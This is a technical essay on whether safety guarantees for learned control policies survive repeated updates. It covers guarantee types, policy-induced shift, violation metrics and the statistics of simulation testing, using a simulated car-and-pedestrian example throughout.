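# Testing in simulation whether safety guarantees for learned policies survive repeated updates

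## What does a safety guarantee promise about a policy that keeps changing?

In control engineering and reinforcement learning, a *policy* is the rule a controller uses to choose its action in each situation. Engineers often learn or tune this rule using data instead of writing it by hand. A *safety guarantee* for a learned policy is a mathematical statement, usually probabilistic, about how often or how badly the system will violate the conditions its designers set. Learning usually continues after the first pass, and each update changes how the controller behaves, so a guarantee that held for the old policy may fail for the new one. One way to check is to run the new policy many times in a simulator, a program that computes how the system and its surroundings respond to each action, and count the failures.

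A car passing a pedestrian makes a convenient example. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, simulate one. Their policy is very simple, a plan of 50 velocities for the car, one per time step. The pedestrian walks at a steady pace with a little random wobble and swerves away from the car, more sharply the closer it comes. One simulated pass from start to finish is a *run*. The *constraint*, meaning the condition the system must meet, is that car and pedestrian stay at least 0.8 distance units apart. After 1,000 runs the algorithm computes a new plan from what it has recorded, and this cycle of collecting runs and then updating is a *round*. (The literature is untidy here. Reinforcement learning papers use "episode" for a run, while the pedestrian paper uses it for a round.)

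The standard framework for such problems in reinforcement learning is the constrained Markov decision process, which Eitan Altman set out in 1999. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) lists its parts, which include states (where the car and the pedestrian are), actions, and probabilities for the next state given the present state and action. Each step also earns a reward, say for progress toward the goal, and incurs a cost, say 1 whenever the car is too close and 0 otherwise. The learner looks for the policy with the highest average total reward among those whose average total cost stays within a limit, d. Most papers also give later steps slightly less weight than earlier ones, but this matters little here.

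### Four forms of guarantee

The cost limit is itself the most familiar guarantee. In words, the cost of a run, averaged over runs, is at most d:

E[c₀ + c₁ + … + c_T] ≤ d

Here c_t is the cost at step t, and E is the average over all the runs the policy could produce. Because the limit applies only to this average, policies that behave very differently can satisfy it. With d = 5, a car that is too close for five steps in every run meets the limit, and so does a car that is never too close in nine runs out of ten but is too close for all 50 steps of the tenth.

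Which policies the limit covers depends on the algorithm. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, sort algorithms by whether they come with a proof of safety during training or only after convergence, when learning has settled on a final policy. Most of the algorithms in their table that learn by interacting with the environment under a cost limit have no safety proof. Five have a proof for the final policy only, and only DOPE has one for training as well. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) presents an algorithm, CPO, with a guarantee of "near-constraint satisfaction at each iteration".

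A chance constraint concerns whole runs. A run is safe with probability at least 1−α, where α is the permitted failure rate:

P(no violation at any step of the run) ≥ 1 − α

With α = 0.1, the car must keep its distance throughout at least nine runs out of ten, and how close it comes in the tenth doesn't matter. The pedestrian paper sets this as a goal for each round separately. If the cost counts unsafe steps, a cost limit of d = α is enough to guarantee the chance constraint, because the probability of at least one unsafe step cannot exceed the average number of unsafe steps per run. However, a policy can meet the chance constraint and still exceed the cost limit. If 5% of runs have 20 unsafe steps each and the rest have none, 95% of runs are safe, but the average is one unsafe step per run, ten times a limit of 0.1.

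In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) used this link to train a humanoid robot and a drone. They found that training on only the yes-or-no outcome of a run tended to stall learning, possibly because the outcome carries so little information. They instead trained on a cumulative cost that implies the chance constraint, up to a small correction.

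The strictest form has no failure rate in it. The state never leaves a safe set:

x(t) ∈ C for every time t from 0 to T

Here x(t) is the state at time t, and C is the set of states the designers accept, which for the car means all states with a gap of at least 0.8. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (2021) ranks this "hard" level above probabilistic constraints, and both above "soft" constraints, which training only encourages the policy to meet. A hard guarantee can cover all rounds together, because a safety filter checks whatever action the current policy proposes and replaces it if it is unsafe, before the system executes it. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines its field by hard guarantees during both learning and deployment. However, according to *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025), hard safety requires an accurate model,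 an optimisation problem that has a solution whenever the filter must solve it, and a willingness to accept overly cautious behaviour. When the model is uncertain, researchers attach a probability to the safe set, which gives a chance constraint in different notation.

The last form compares two policies. The new policy is no worse than the old one, give or take a small loss ζ:

P(V_new ≥ V_old − ζ) > 1 − δ

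V is the average total reward, and δ is the probability, over the data, that the comparison is wrong. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (Engelen, Pérez and Suilen, 2025) uses this definition when the learner has only a fixed set of records from the old policy and cannot collect more. *Smoothing Policies and Safe Policy Gradients* (2019) traces the idea to Kakade and Langford, who in 2002 mixed an old policy with a greedier one and proved a lower bound on the improvement.

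"Safe" here means only that an update lowers the policy's performance, as measured by the reward, by no more than ζ. If a car hit pedestrians under the old policy and the reward didn't penalize this, the car may still hit them under the new policy without violating the guarantee. The guarantee also covers only one update. After K updates that each satisfy it, the policy may have lost as much as Kζ relative to the original policy.

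### Each round, or all of them?

A separate guarantee for each round is much weaker than a guarantee for the whole course of learning. If each round's guarantee has a 5% chance of being false, then without further assumptions, the chance that at least one of 20 is false could be as high as 20 × 5% = 100%.

Mestres and colleagues prove that if the first policy satisfies the constraint, then with probability at least 1−Kδ every policy produced over K updates also satisfies it, within a tolerance. Here δ is the probability, allowed at each update, that the sample of runs is misleading. The tolerance shrinks as the number of runs per update grows, down to a floor set by any systematic bias in the estimates. If the first policy is unsafe, the violation decays toward the same tolerance over successive updates. The probability bound falls linearly with K. With δ = 0.001, it is 90% over 100 updates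 and zero over 1,000.

### What α and δ refer to

Many guarantees for learned controllers contain two nested probabilities. The designer collects *calibration runs* and uses them to set a safety margin that allows for the controller's prediction errors. The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1−δ over the calibration runs, a new run is safe with probability at least 1−α.

P_calibration[ P_new run(safe) ≥ 1 − α ] ≥ 1 − δ

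The inner probability is over the new run, whose starting point and pedestrian behavior are random, with the calibration runs and therefore the margin held fixed. The outer probability is over the random draw of the calibration runs. A batch of runs may happen to contain mostly calm pedestrians, which makes the margin too small.

If 100 teams each collected their own 1,000 calibration runs for the same car, with α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 as in the pedestrian simulation, on average at least 95 teams would get a car that is safe in at least 90% of new runs. The others might get a car that is safe in only 87%, for example, and would find out only from fresh runs.

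A simpler, *marginal* version gives one probability, 1−α, over the calibration runs and the new run together. It averages over lucky and unlucky batches of calibration runs, so it doesn't show how good any particular team's car is. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) gives formulas for both versions. By these formulas, with 1,000 calibration runs and the values above, the marginal version sets the margin at the 901st smallest error, and the stronger, nested version sets it at the 939th.

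### Why an update can void the guarantee

The guarantee depends on the calibration runs and the new runs coming from the same distribution, but the policy partly determines that distribution. How pedestrians step out in front of a slow car is poor evidence of how they behave in front of a fast one. If the designer calibrates with the slow car, obtains a small margin and lets the planner use it, the new plan changes how pedestrians move, and the old errors no longer describe the new ones. This change in the distribution of runs, caused by changing the policy, is called *policy-induced shift*. Recalibrating alone does not solve the problem, because a new margin leads to a new plan, which changes pedestrian behaviour again.

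In their 2026 paper, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues construct a case in which one update reduces the share of safe runs from 100% to zero. The state is a single number x, which starts between 0 and 1 and must not fall below 0. In the controller's model, a positive input raises x, but in the real system it lowers x. The calibration policy applies a constant input of -0.3, so x rises and every run is safe. The designer then measures the model's error in these runs and finds that a margin of about 1.34 covers 90% of them.

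A new controller uses that margin. Its model has the direction of the input's effect wrong, so when it applies a strong positive input to guard against model error, it drives x below 0 in every run. The model error now also exceeds the margin in every run, because the error grows with the size of the input. The statistics were correct, but the margin was calculated for the policy that produced the data, and the designer deployed a different one.

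This example was built to fail, and a model with the wrong sign is an extreme case. It proves that the guarantee can fail completely, but it doesn't show how often that happens in practice.

Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Conformal Policy Control* that under policy-induced shift, the agent does not know how the world will respond to an action, but it knows exactly how likely each candidate policy is to choose that action. If the world itself stays the same, these probabilities are the only difference between past and future runs. They use them to bound the expected loss of a policy that nobody has yet run. They also warn that a designer who estimates the risk of many candidates and picks the boldest one that looks safe will tend to pick one whose risk was underestimated.

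### Proving a guarantee and testing it

A safety theorem proves that a guarantee holds under certain assumptions. A simulation test runs an actual program and counts violations. The program may break the theorem's assumptions, replace exact steps with approximations, or contain bugs, and any of these can produce violations that the theorem appears to rule out. A test can therefore show that a guarantee fails in practice without disproving the theorem.

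Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that the program they ran departs from their theorem. Their experiments did not meet the theorem's requirements on the number of runs per update or the size of the update step, and their estimates rely on standard shortcuts whose bias they cannot bound tightly. In a task where the humanoid learns to crawl, they lowered the permitted height from 0.3 to 0.2 metres during training, although the theorem assumes a fixed constraint. The walking robot still broke its constraints far less often than one trained with the same rewards by PPO, a standard algorithm with no safety constraint. This result is decent evidence about the program but hardly any for the theorem, because the program did not meet the theorem's conditions. For the same reason, a bad result would not have counted against the theorem.

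CPO has a similar gap. *Fault Identification Enhancement with Reinforcement Learning (FIERL)* (2024) explains that the practical version replaces the objective and the cost constraint with linear approximations around the current policy. The resulting policies can violate the constraint, so the algorithm needs a recovery procedure. Wachi and colleagues leave CPO's entry in the safety column blank, despite its theorem. In safe policy improvement, the gap concerns the amount of data. Engelen and colleagues note that researchers commonly set the threshold for "enough data" by hand instead of using the sample sizes the theory requires.

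Sometimes the theorem itself is wrong, and simulation may be a poor way to find out. The Soft-SPIBB algorithms did well in their inventors' experiments, and the inventors described them as provably safe. The proof assumed that uncertainty about the next step is never much larger than uncertainty about the present one. In *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations*, Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022) refuted this assumption with a small example in which a starting state has one action, which leads to any of n end states with equal probability. The end states share the starting state's visits among them, so the uncertainty about each is on average at least √n times the uncertainty about the starting state. If the algorithm weights each later step by 0.95, two end states are enough to break the assumption.

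## Which violations show that a guarantee has failed?

A violation in simulation counts against a guarantee only if the guarantee rules it out. A single collision refutes "the car never comes too close", but not "the car keeps its distance in at least 90% of runs", which allows one bad run in ten. Testers therefore have to work out which observations would contradict the guarantee before they count violations.

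| Guarantee | Violation | What refutes the guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| The state never leaves the safe set | An exit from the set | One exit |
| A run is safe with probability at least 1−α | An unsafe run | A failure rate above α |
| The average cost per run is at most d | A run that costs more than d | An average cost above d |
| The state approaches its target at a given rate | A state farther from the target than the rate allows | One such state, or a rate of such runs above α if the guarantee is probabilistic |
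| The controller can always find a safe action | An optimisation problem with no solution | One such problem |

If the whole guarantee holds only with probability 1−δ, one bad result cannot refute it. For δ = 0.05, a tester must repeat the whole procedure, including the calibration or training, and find that more than 5% of the repetitions fail.

Theoretical guarantees usually limit discounted cost, which gives later steps less weight, while tests often add up the undiscounted cost. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a set of simulated robot tasks for comparing safe learning algorithms, defines the limit on discounted cost but counts a policy as safe if its undiscounted cost stays below 25. A policy that incurs a cost of 0.1 at each of 1,000 steps has an undiscounted cost of 100, but its discounted cost is only about 10 with a discount factor of 0.99 per step. Because costs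 are never negative, a policy that passes the undiscounted test also meets the discounted limit, but one that fails the test may still meet that limit.

### Falling energy and missing solutions

A *Lyapunov function*, V, measures how far a system is from its target state, much as energy measures how far a pendulum is from rest. In their 2026 paper on robust controllers, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues choose inputs so that V falls at a rate of at least cV, where c is a constant. This gives a shrinking bound on the distance from the target. For V = x² and c = 2, the bound is

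|x(t)| ≤ e^(−t) |x(0)|

A state that starts at distance 1 from the target must be within 0.37 of it after one second and within 0.30 after 1.2 seconds. Suppose the state is 0.1 away after one second and drifts back out to 0.2 by 1.2 seconds. V has quadrupled when it should have been falling, but the state is inside the bound, so the guarantee on the distance still holds.

The controller's inputs make V fall in the real system whenever the model's error is no larger than the safety margin r. If the controller found a valid input and V rose anyway, the error must have exceeded r.

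Sometimes there is no valid input to find. To keep a system in its safe set, the same paper's controller repeatedly solves a small optimisation problem, choosing the input closest to the one it would otherwise use among those that satisfy a safety condition. If the safe set is x ≥ 0, and the model treats the input u as the rate at which x changes, the condition is

u + γx ≥ r

The constant γ determines how quickly x may fall as it nears the edge. In the wrong-sign example of the previous section, the margin was about 1.34 and the input was unlimited, so a solution always existed. But if γ = 1 and the motor can deliver at most u = 1, no available input satisfies the condition when x is below 0.34.

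When the controller has no solution, the system may still be inside the safe set and may stay there. But the theorem doesn't apply, because it assumes that a safe input exists at every state. A larger margin makes such failures more likely, so an update that raises the margin to improve safety can leave the controller without a solution at states where it used to have one.

The car's guarantee in the pedestrian paper likewise holds only when the planning problem has a solution, so the measured safety rate depends on how the tester counts runs without one. Suppose 100 of 1,000 runs hit an unsolvable problem and the tester drops them. If 27 of the other 900 are unsafe, the safety rate is 97%. If all 100 dropped runs count as failures, it is 87.3%, which misses a 90% target. It is sensible to decide beforehand what the controller does when it has no solution, such as braking, and to simulate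 that as part of the run.

### When the premise fails but nothing collides

The premise of the argument for the car's safety is that the pedestrian stays within the safety margin of the predicted path, and the outcome is that the car and pedestrian stay at least 0.8 apart. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues connect the two by planning for a gap of 0.8 plus the margin between the car and the pedestrian's predicted position.

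With a margin of 0.5, the car keeps at least 1.3 from where it expects the pedestrian to be. Suppose the planned gap is exactly 1.3. If the pedestrian strays 0.4 toward the car, the gap is still 0.9. If the pedestrian strays 0.7 toward the car, the gap is 0.6, and both the premise and the outcome have failed. If the pedestrian strays 0.7 directly away from the car, the gap is 2.0 and nobody is in danger, but the premise has failed by the same amount.

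Coverage, the share of runs in which the error stays within the margin, is a stricter test than the safety rate. If the planner works correctly, coverage of 90% implies a safety rate of at least 90%. But a safety rate of 99% is compatible with coverage of only 70% if most of the large errors point away from the car or occur while it is far away.

Coverage of 70% refutes the claim about the margin, which was the reason for believing that "at least 90% of runs are safe". It doesn't refute the safety claim itself, and some of the simulations described later lost coverage without a collision. But I would not rely on the remaining safety rate after an update, because the next plan may take the car to the places where pedestrians turn up unexpectedly.

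In rarer cases, the car comes too close even though the error stays within the margin and the planner has a solution. A single such run shows that the program contains a bug or the argument has a gap. No permitted failure rate can account for it, because the step from premise to outcome is geometric and involves no probability.

The premise is fairly easy to check in a simulator, because the tester knows the true dynamics and can compute the model's error directly. But a program records the state only at intervals, so it can miss both the largest error and a brief exit from the safe set. The 2026 paper includes a method for bounding the error between samples.

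Other premises can't be checked from a single run. The pedestrian paper assumes that the first margin is large enough for the first plan, and that there is a limit to how sharply pedestrians respond to a change in the car's behaviour. A tester can check the first margin by simulating the first round many times before any update. If that margin is too small, a later violation may not be caused by the updates.

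### How averages hide violations

Suppose the cost limit is 25 and the average costs in four successive rounds are 10, 40, 10 and 40. Their mean equals the limit, but two of the four policies exceeded it by 15 each, so the summed overshoot is 30.

The theory of online constrained decision problems, in which a learner must act while it is still finding out how its environment works, has a name for each way of counting. *Weak violation* adds up all the differences from the limit, so a cheap round cancels an expensive one. *Strong violation* adds up only the excesses:

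weak violation = max(0, Σ (C_k − d))

strong violation = Σ max(0, C_k − d)

C_k is the expected cost of the policy in round k. For the four rounds above, weak violation is 0 and strong violation is 30. Zuo, Wang and He (2026), in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*, argue for the strong version with the examples of power grids, where repeated overloads add up to mechanical or thermal stress, and automated anaesthesia, where a few severe breaches may do irreversible harm. A light dose on Tuesday doesn't make up for an overdose on Monday. (Their constraint requires a value to stay above a threshold, so in their formulas a violation is a shortfall.)

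Swings like this are common in practice. Many algorithms penalize unsafe behavior, raising the penalty weight when the policy exceeds the limit and lowering it when the policy is under. By the time the weight is high enough, the policy has been over the limit for a while, and the high weight then pushes it further below the limit than necessary.

How much a theorem guarantees depends on how violation is measured. Zuo and colleagues list two earlier methods whose final policy provably converges, with bounds on strong violation that grow with the number of rounds T as T^0.93 and T^(6/7). Both bounds grow more slowly than T, so the average overshoot per round goes to zero, but the guaranteed rate is very slow. Ignoring logarithmic factors, halving the bound on average overshoot takes 128 times as many rounds for the T^(6/7) method and about 20,000 times as many for the T^0.93 method.

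Three other methods have better bounds, which grow as √T, but their convergence result applies only to an average of the policies used so far. This can also conceal a violation, because the average can meet the limit while the current policy exceeds it. For example, a mixture of the four policies above has an expected cost of 25, which is exactly the limit, but the final policy has a cost of 40.

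FlexDOME, the algorithm that Zuo and colleagues propose, tightens the limit by a margin that starts large and shrinks as the learner gathers data. Earlier work also used margins, but its proofs relied on a generous margin in one round offsetting an inadequate one in another. This doesn't work under strong violation, so FlexDOME's margin can't shrink faster than the learner's errors do. The resulting bound on strong violation is constant apart from logarithmic factors. But the bound on the total shortfall in reward grows as T^(5/6), faster than the √T for the three methods with averaged policies.

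Even strong violation removes only the averaging across rounds, since C_k is still an average over the runs within a round.

Strong violation also tends to be overestimated in testing. The theory uses the true expected cost, but a tester has only an estimate from a finite number of runs. If the policy's true cost is exactly at the limit of 25 and the estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2, the estimate will be too high about half the time. Strong violation adds up those excesses and ignores the low estimates. On average, a policy that never exceeded its limit will appear to overshoot by about 0.8 per round, or 80 over 100 rounds. Weak violation is much less affected because the errors mostly cancel.

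### Metrics for violations during training

Experimental papers usually report the cost of the final policy, which doesn't show how earlier policies behaved during training. Several recent metrics are meant to measure this.

*Cumulative violation*, from Tomilin and colleagues, is the average overshoot during training as a fraction of the limit d, counting safe rounds as zero. If all rounds are equally long, it equals strong violation divided by both d and the number of rounds. A value of 0.5 means that the overshoot averaged half the limit.

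*CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026), a paper on returning to safety faster after a violation, counts rounds instead. Its *violation frequency* is the share of rounds with a cost above the limit, excluding the first 30% of training (150 of the 500 rounds in its settings). *Time to safety* is the number of rounds from the start of a violation until the cost is back within the limit.

Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, examine how unsafe steps are grouped within a run. They show two simulated paths with similar total costs, but one spends eight consecutive steps in the forbidden zone and the other never more than three. They consider long stays more harmful and less useful for learning, because brief entries show the learner where the boundary is. To compute their metric, *expected maximum consecutive cost steps* (EMCC),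 they divide the longest unbroken stretch of unsafe steps in each run by the run's length, then average the largest value from each batch of runs. They compute it separately for each third of training and can restrict the average to the worst batches.

Three invented training histories of ten rounds each show how much these metrics can differ. Every run lasts 100 steps, each unsafe step counts as 1 toward the limit of 25, and all runs within a round are alike. Unsafe steps come in pairs in the "swinging" history, in stretches of five in the "bad start" history, and in one unbroken stretch per run in the "slightly over" history.

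| | Swinging | Bad start | Slightly over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per round | 40, 10, five times over | 75, 50, then 15 eight times | 26 nine times, then 24 |
| Mean cost | 25 | 24.5 | 25.8 |
| Weak violation | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Strong violation | 75 | 75 | 9 |
| Cumulative violation | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.036 |
| Violation frequency | 43% | 0% | 86% |
| Time to safety (rounds) | 1 | 2 | 9 |
| EMCC | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.26 |

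"Slightly over" is the safest history by a factor of eight when measured by cumulative violation, but it is the worst by every other metric in the table except strong violation. "Bad start" has a violation frequency of zero, even though its first policy reached three times the limit, because both of its unsafe rounds fall within the first 30% of training. Excluding those rounds may be reasonable if training takes place in a simulator and only the later policies matter, but it would be a poor way to judge a robot that learns around people.

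Time to safety is also incomplete, because it is defined only for violations that end. If an algorithm exceeds the limit and never recovers, that violation has no value unless the tester assigns one. Skipping these cases will make the worst algorithms look better than they are.

EMCC doesn't depend on the limit. In the last round of "slightly over", the cost is 24, which is allowed, but the round still scores 0.24. EMCC also depends on the batch size, because it takes the maximum within each batch. The algorithms that Eckel and colleagues compare include two that collect ten or more runs between updates and three that collect one. If 10% of runs contain a long unsafe stretch, 10% of one-run batches and 65% of ten-run batches will contain at least one. Algorithms with larger batches will therefore tend to score worse even if their individual runs are equally safe.

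These numbers are only as reliable as the cost signal used to calculate them. In CRAX, some tasks assign a fixed cost to every step in which the robot exceeds a speed limit by any amount, while others assign a higher cost the further it goes past a threshold. A cost of 25 may therefore mean 25 trivial violations in one task and a few serious ones in another.

I think strong violation or cumulative violation is the best starting point for testing a guarantee, provided the tester corrects for estimation noise. Either is zero exactly when every round meets its limit. The other metrics are more useful for describing the kind of failure.

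### Zero violation, sometimes after a delay

Some guarantees allow violations for a while and forbid them afterwards. In *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Shu and colleagues (2026) study learners that pursue several goals at once, such as speed and low energy use, under cost limits. They prove three versions of their safety result, each of which holds with probability at least 1−δ.

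In the version with the strongest assumptions, the learner starts with a policy that satisfies every limit by a margin, and it knows that policy's cost. Every policy it then executes has zero violation in every round. If the learner has the safe policy but doesn't know its cost, it first runs that policy repeatedly to estimate the cost, still with zero violation. If it has no safe policy to start with, violations may occur during an initial estimation phase, but not afterward.

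"Zero violation" here means that the expected cost is within the limit. Before each run, the algorithm tosses a weighted coin to choose between the known safe policy and a new candidate. If the limit is 25, the safe policy costs 10, and the learner's cautious estimate for the candidate is 40, the algorithm uses each with probability one half, for an expected cost of at most 25. These are the same costs as in the 10, 40, 10, 40 example, where strong violation was 30, but here it is zero because the executed policy includes the coin toss. Half of the runs may still follow a policy that costs 40.

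In the first round, the candidate policy acts at random. With runs of 100 steps, a maximum cost of 1 per step, and the same limit and safe policy, the algorithm would choose this random policy with probability one sixth. A bad run under that policy would not contradict the theorem. To check the guarantee, a tester has to freeze the learner at a given round and simulate many runs from there, with the algorithm choosing at random between the candidate and the safe policy in each run.

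In the version with an estimation phase, the theorem limits total violation to the number of steps per run times the number of rounds in the phase. Costs are at most 1 per step, so any behaviour during the phase would satisfy this limit. The theorem does show that the phase ends, and that the bound on its length barely depends on how long training continues afterwards.

The phase may still be long. The number of rounds that Li and colleagues show is sufficient grows with the fourth power of the run length and the square of the number of states. For a toy problem with ten-step runs, ten states, two actions and a policy that can stay 1 below the limit, the formula gives about two million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. This is a worst-case bound, and the real phase could be much shorter. But a simulation could exceed the limit in every one of 100,000 rounds without contradicting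 the theorem.

The algorithm determines when the phase ends, so the tester can read the end point from the log. The expected cost may exceed the limit before that point. If it exceeds the limit in even one round afterward, the whole training run counts as a failure, and the theorem allows at most a fraction δ of training runs to fail in this way.

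## How many simulated runs does it take to confirm or refute a guarantee?

Suppose a fixed policy has a guarantee that at least 90% of its runs are safe. If the simulated runs are independent and come from the same distribution, the number that contain a violation follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in repeated tosses of a weighted coin.

### Runs without a violation

The simplest outcome is a test with no violations. If the true failure rate were p, the chance of n clean runs in a row would be (1−p)^n. Once that chance is 5% or less, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p:

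(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Ruling out a failure rate of p at 95% confidence takes about 3/p runs without a failure. Ruling out a tenfold lower failure rate takes about ten times as many runs, but raising the confidence level takes relatively few more. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak, 2026) gives bounds that have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of being wrong. At that level, ruling out a 1% failure rate takes 2,062 runs without a failure, about seven times as many as at 95% confidence.

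The 29-run test often rejects policies that meet the guarantee. A policy that fails in 5% of runs, half the rate the guarantee allows, gets through 29 runs without a violation only 23% of the time. To reject fewer of these policies at the same 95% confidence, the tester can decide in advance to accept up to one violation in 46 runs, or up to two in 61.

No number of runs without a failure can confirm a guarantee that the state never leaves the safe set, since even 2,995 such runs are compatible with a failure rate just under 0.1%. When failures are as rare as one run in a million, testing by counting them takes about three million runs, so testers use methods that search for failures directly.

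### The exact interval

When a test does contain violations, the standard tool is the Clopper-Pearson interval, which comes straight from the binomial distribution. For k violations in n runs, its two ends are

upper: the largest p for which P(k or fewer violations) ≥ 0.05

lower: the smallest p for which P(k or more violations) ≥ 0.05

With 50 violations in 500 runs, the failure rate is below 12.5% with 95% confidence, and above 7.9% with the same confidence.

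Many papers use a quicker approximation, the measured rate plus or minus about two standard errors. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark for robot policies, reports that with ten runs per task this gives about ±19 percentage points near a 90% success rate. The interval would then extend to 109%. Rates in safety tests are nearly always close to 0 or 1. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, calls the approximation unreliable there and recommends the exact interval or Wilson's, which stays between 0 and 1.

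Published bounds also differ in whether they are one-sided or two-sided. For 20 successes in 20 trials, the survey gives a lower bound of 83.2%, which comes from a two-sided interval with a 2.5% chance of error at each end. The one-sided bound, which puts the whole 5% at the lower end, is 86.1%. A safety guarantee sets only an upper limit on the failure rate, so the bounds below are one-sided unless marked otherwise.

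The exact interval is slightly too cautious because the count can only be a whole number. Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024), in *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?*, remove the excess caution by adding a random number between 0 and 1 to the count of successes. With this method, 28 clean runs rule out a 10% failure rate for 96% of the possible random numbers. Saving one run may be worthwhile on a physical robot, but in a simulator it is easier to do the 29th run.

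### An example with 500 runs

Suppose the tester simulates 500 runs of the policy that should be safe in at least 90% of them.

| Violations | Measured safety rate | Conclusion at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 38 | 92.4% or more | Confirms the guarantee |
| 39 to 61 | 87.8% to 92.2% | Settles nothing |
| 62 or more | 87.6% or less | Refutes the guarantee |

A policy with a failure rate of exactly 10% would produce 62 or more violations in about 4.7% of such tests, and 38 or fewer in about 4.0%.

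A 500-run test is often inconclusive when a policy's true failure rate is close to the 10% limit. If the policy fails in 12% of runs, the test has only a 41% chance of refuting the guarantee, and if it fails in 8%, the test has the same chance of confirming it. A 90% chance of confirming the guarantee at an 8% failure rate requires roughly 1,800 runs. At 9%, it requires about 7,400, because halving the distance to the limit roughly quadruples the number of runs needed.

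Small tests often fail to refute a false guarantee. With ten runs, it takes four violations to refute a 90% guarantee, and a policy that fails in 30% of runs will produce fewer than four 65% of the time. Finding no significant breach in such a test is therefore only weak evidence that the guarantee holds. Tests of this size are common on real robots. *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual number of trials at 10 to 60.

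Even 200 runs may not show which of two methods is safer. Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, simulate two vehicles that must avoid each other. A controller calibrated once had no collisions in 200 test runs, and one recalibrated over several rounds, with a retrained predictor, had three. If both were equally safe, all three collisions would happen with the second controller by chance about 12% of the time.

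### Deciding when to stop

These calculations assume that the tester fixed the number of runs in advance. Vincent and colleagues warn against running a policy until enough favourable outcomes appear. Suppose a tester wants 29 clean runs and sees a violation, so extends the test to 46 runs with one violation allowed, and then if necessary to 61 with two. Each of these tests is valid alone. But a policy with a failure rate of exactly 10% passes at one of the three stages 9% of the time, almost twice the intended error rate. (Testing again after every policy update multiplies the chances for error in a similar way.)

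Sequential tests allow early stopping without this problem. Snyder and colleagues compare two policies by keeping a score that starts at 1. After each pair of runs, they multiply it by 1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀), where r₁ and r₀ are the new and old policies' results on a scale from 0 to 1, and ξ is a weight chosen from earlier results. If the new policy is no better, the score does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The tester can therefore stop and conclude that the new policy is better as soon as the score reaches 20. On existing robot data, this method took up to 70% fewer runs than tests of a fixed size.

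The same idea works for a single guarantee. To try to refute a 90% safety rate, a tester starts a score at 1, doubles it after each violation and multiplies it by 8/9 after each safe run. If the policy fails in 10% of runs, the expected score stays at 1. If it fails in 20% of runs, the score reaches 20 after roughly 75 runs on average.

### Average costs and comparisons

A limit on average cost is harder to test than a failure rate, because a few runs with very high costs can largely determine the average. Suppose the limit is 25 and a policy's cost is 20 in 99% of runs and 1,000 in the rest. Its average cost is 29.8, which breaks the limit. But 37% of tests with 100 runs will contain no high-cost run. Every run in those tests has a cost of 20, so the measured average is 20 and the usual standard error is zero.

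Confirming the limit requires knowing the maximum cost of a run. If the maximum is 1,000, the average would rise from 20 to 25 if just 0.51% of runs reached it, and ruling out that share takes 586 runs that all cost 20. Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound that uses only the range of possible costs, would require about 60,000 runs.

Running both policies on the same simulated scenarios helps test the guarantee that a new policy is no worse than the old one. *Minimum Sufficient Communication for Independent Behaviour Tree Robot Teams* (2026) does this for policies that share less information among robots. Only scenarios where one policy succeeds and the other fails affect the comparison. A candidate passes if, at 95% confidence, its success rate is at most five percentage points below the reference policy's.

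Suppose that in 500 scenarios the new policy succeeds 20 times where the old one fails, and fails 25 times where the old one succeeds. With 97.5% confidence for each bound, the true share of gains is at least 2.5% and the true share of losses is at most 7.3%. The new policy is therefore at most 4.8 points worse, so it just passes. The paper uses fresh scenarios for this final test, which matters because a candidate picked for its good results probably got some of them by chance.

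### Testing a guarantee that depends on calibration

A nested guarantee allows a fraction δ of calibration sets to be bad, so testing it means repeating the calibration many times.

How much coverage varies between calibration sets is known exactly when the policy is fixed and the errors are continuous. If the designer uses the kth smallest of n calibration errors as the margin, the true coverage follows a Beta distribution, a standard distribution for quantities between 0 and 1:

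coverage ~ Beta(k, n + 1 − k)

The mean coverage across calibration sets is k/(n+1). For the marginal guarantee with α = 0.1 and 1,000 calibration runs, k is 901 and the mean is 90.0%. But 48% of calibration sets give less than 90% coverage, and one in twenty gives less than 88.4%. With 200 calibration runs, one in twenty gives less than 86.4%. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) points out that how often a bad calibration set occurs depends on the lower tail of the coverage distribution.

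A single calibration set with 88% coverage does not refute either guarantee. Under the marginal guarantee, about 16% of calibration sets of 200 runs have coverage of 88% or lower. Under the nested guarantee with δ = 0.05, coverage may fall below 90% for up to 5% of sets.

In each repetition, the tester collects new calibration runs, computes a new margin, and measures its coverage on separate runs. The calibration set is bad if coverage is below 90%. The number of bad sets is again binomial. With 100 calibration sets and δ = 0.05, ten or more bad sets refute the guarantee, zero or one confirms it, and any number from two to nine is inconclusive. Confirming the guarantee takes at least 59 sets, and with only 59, none can be bad.

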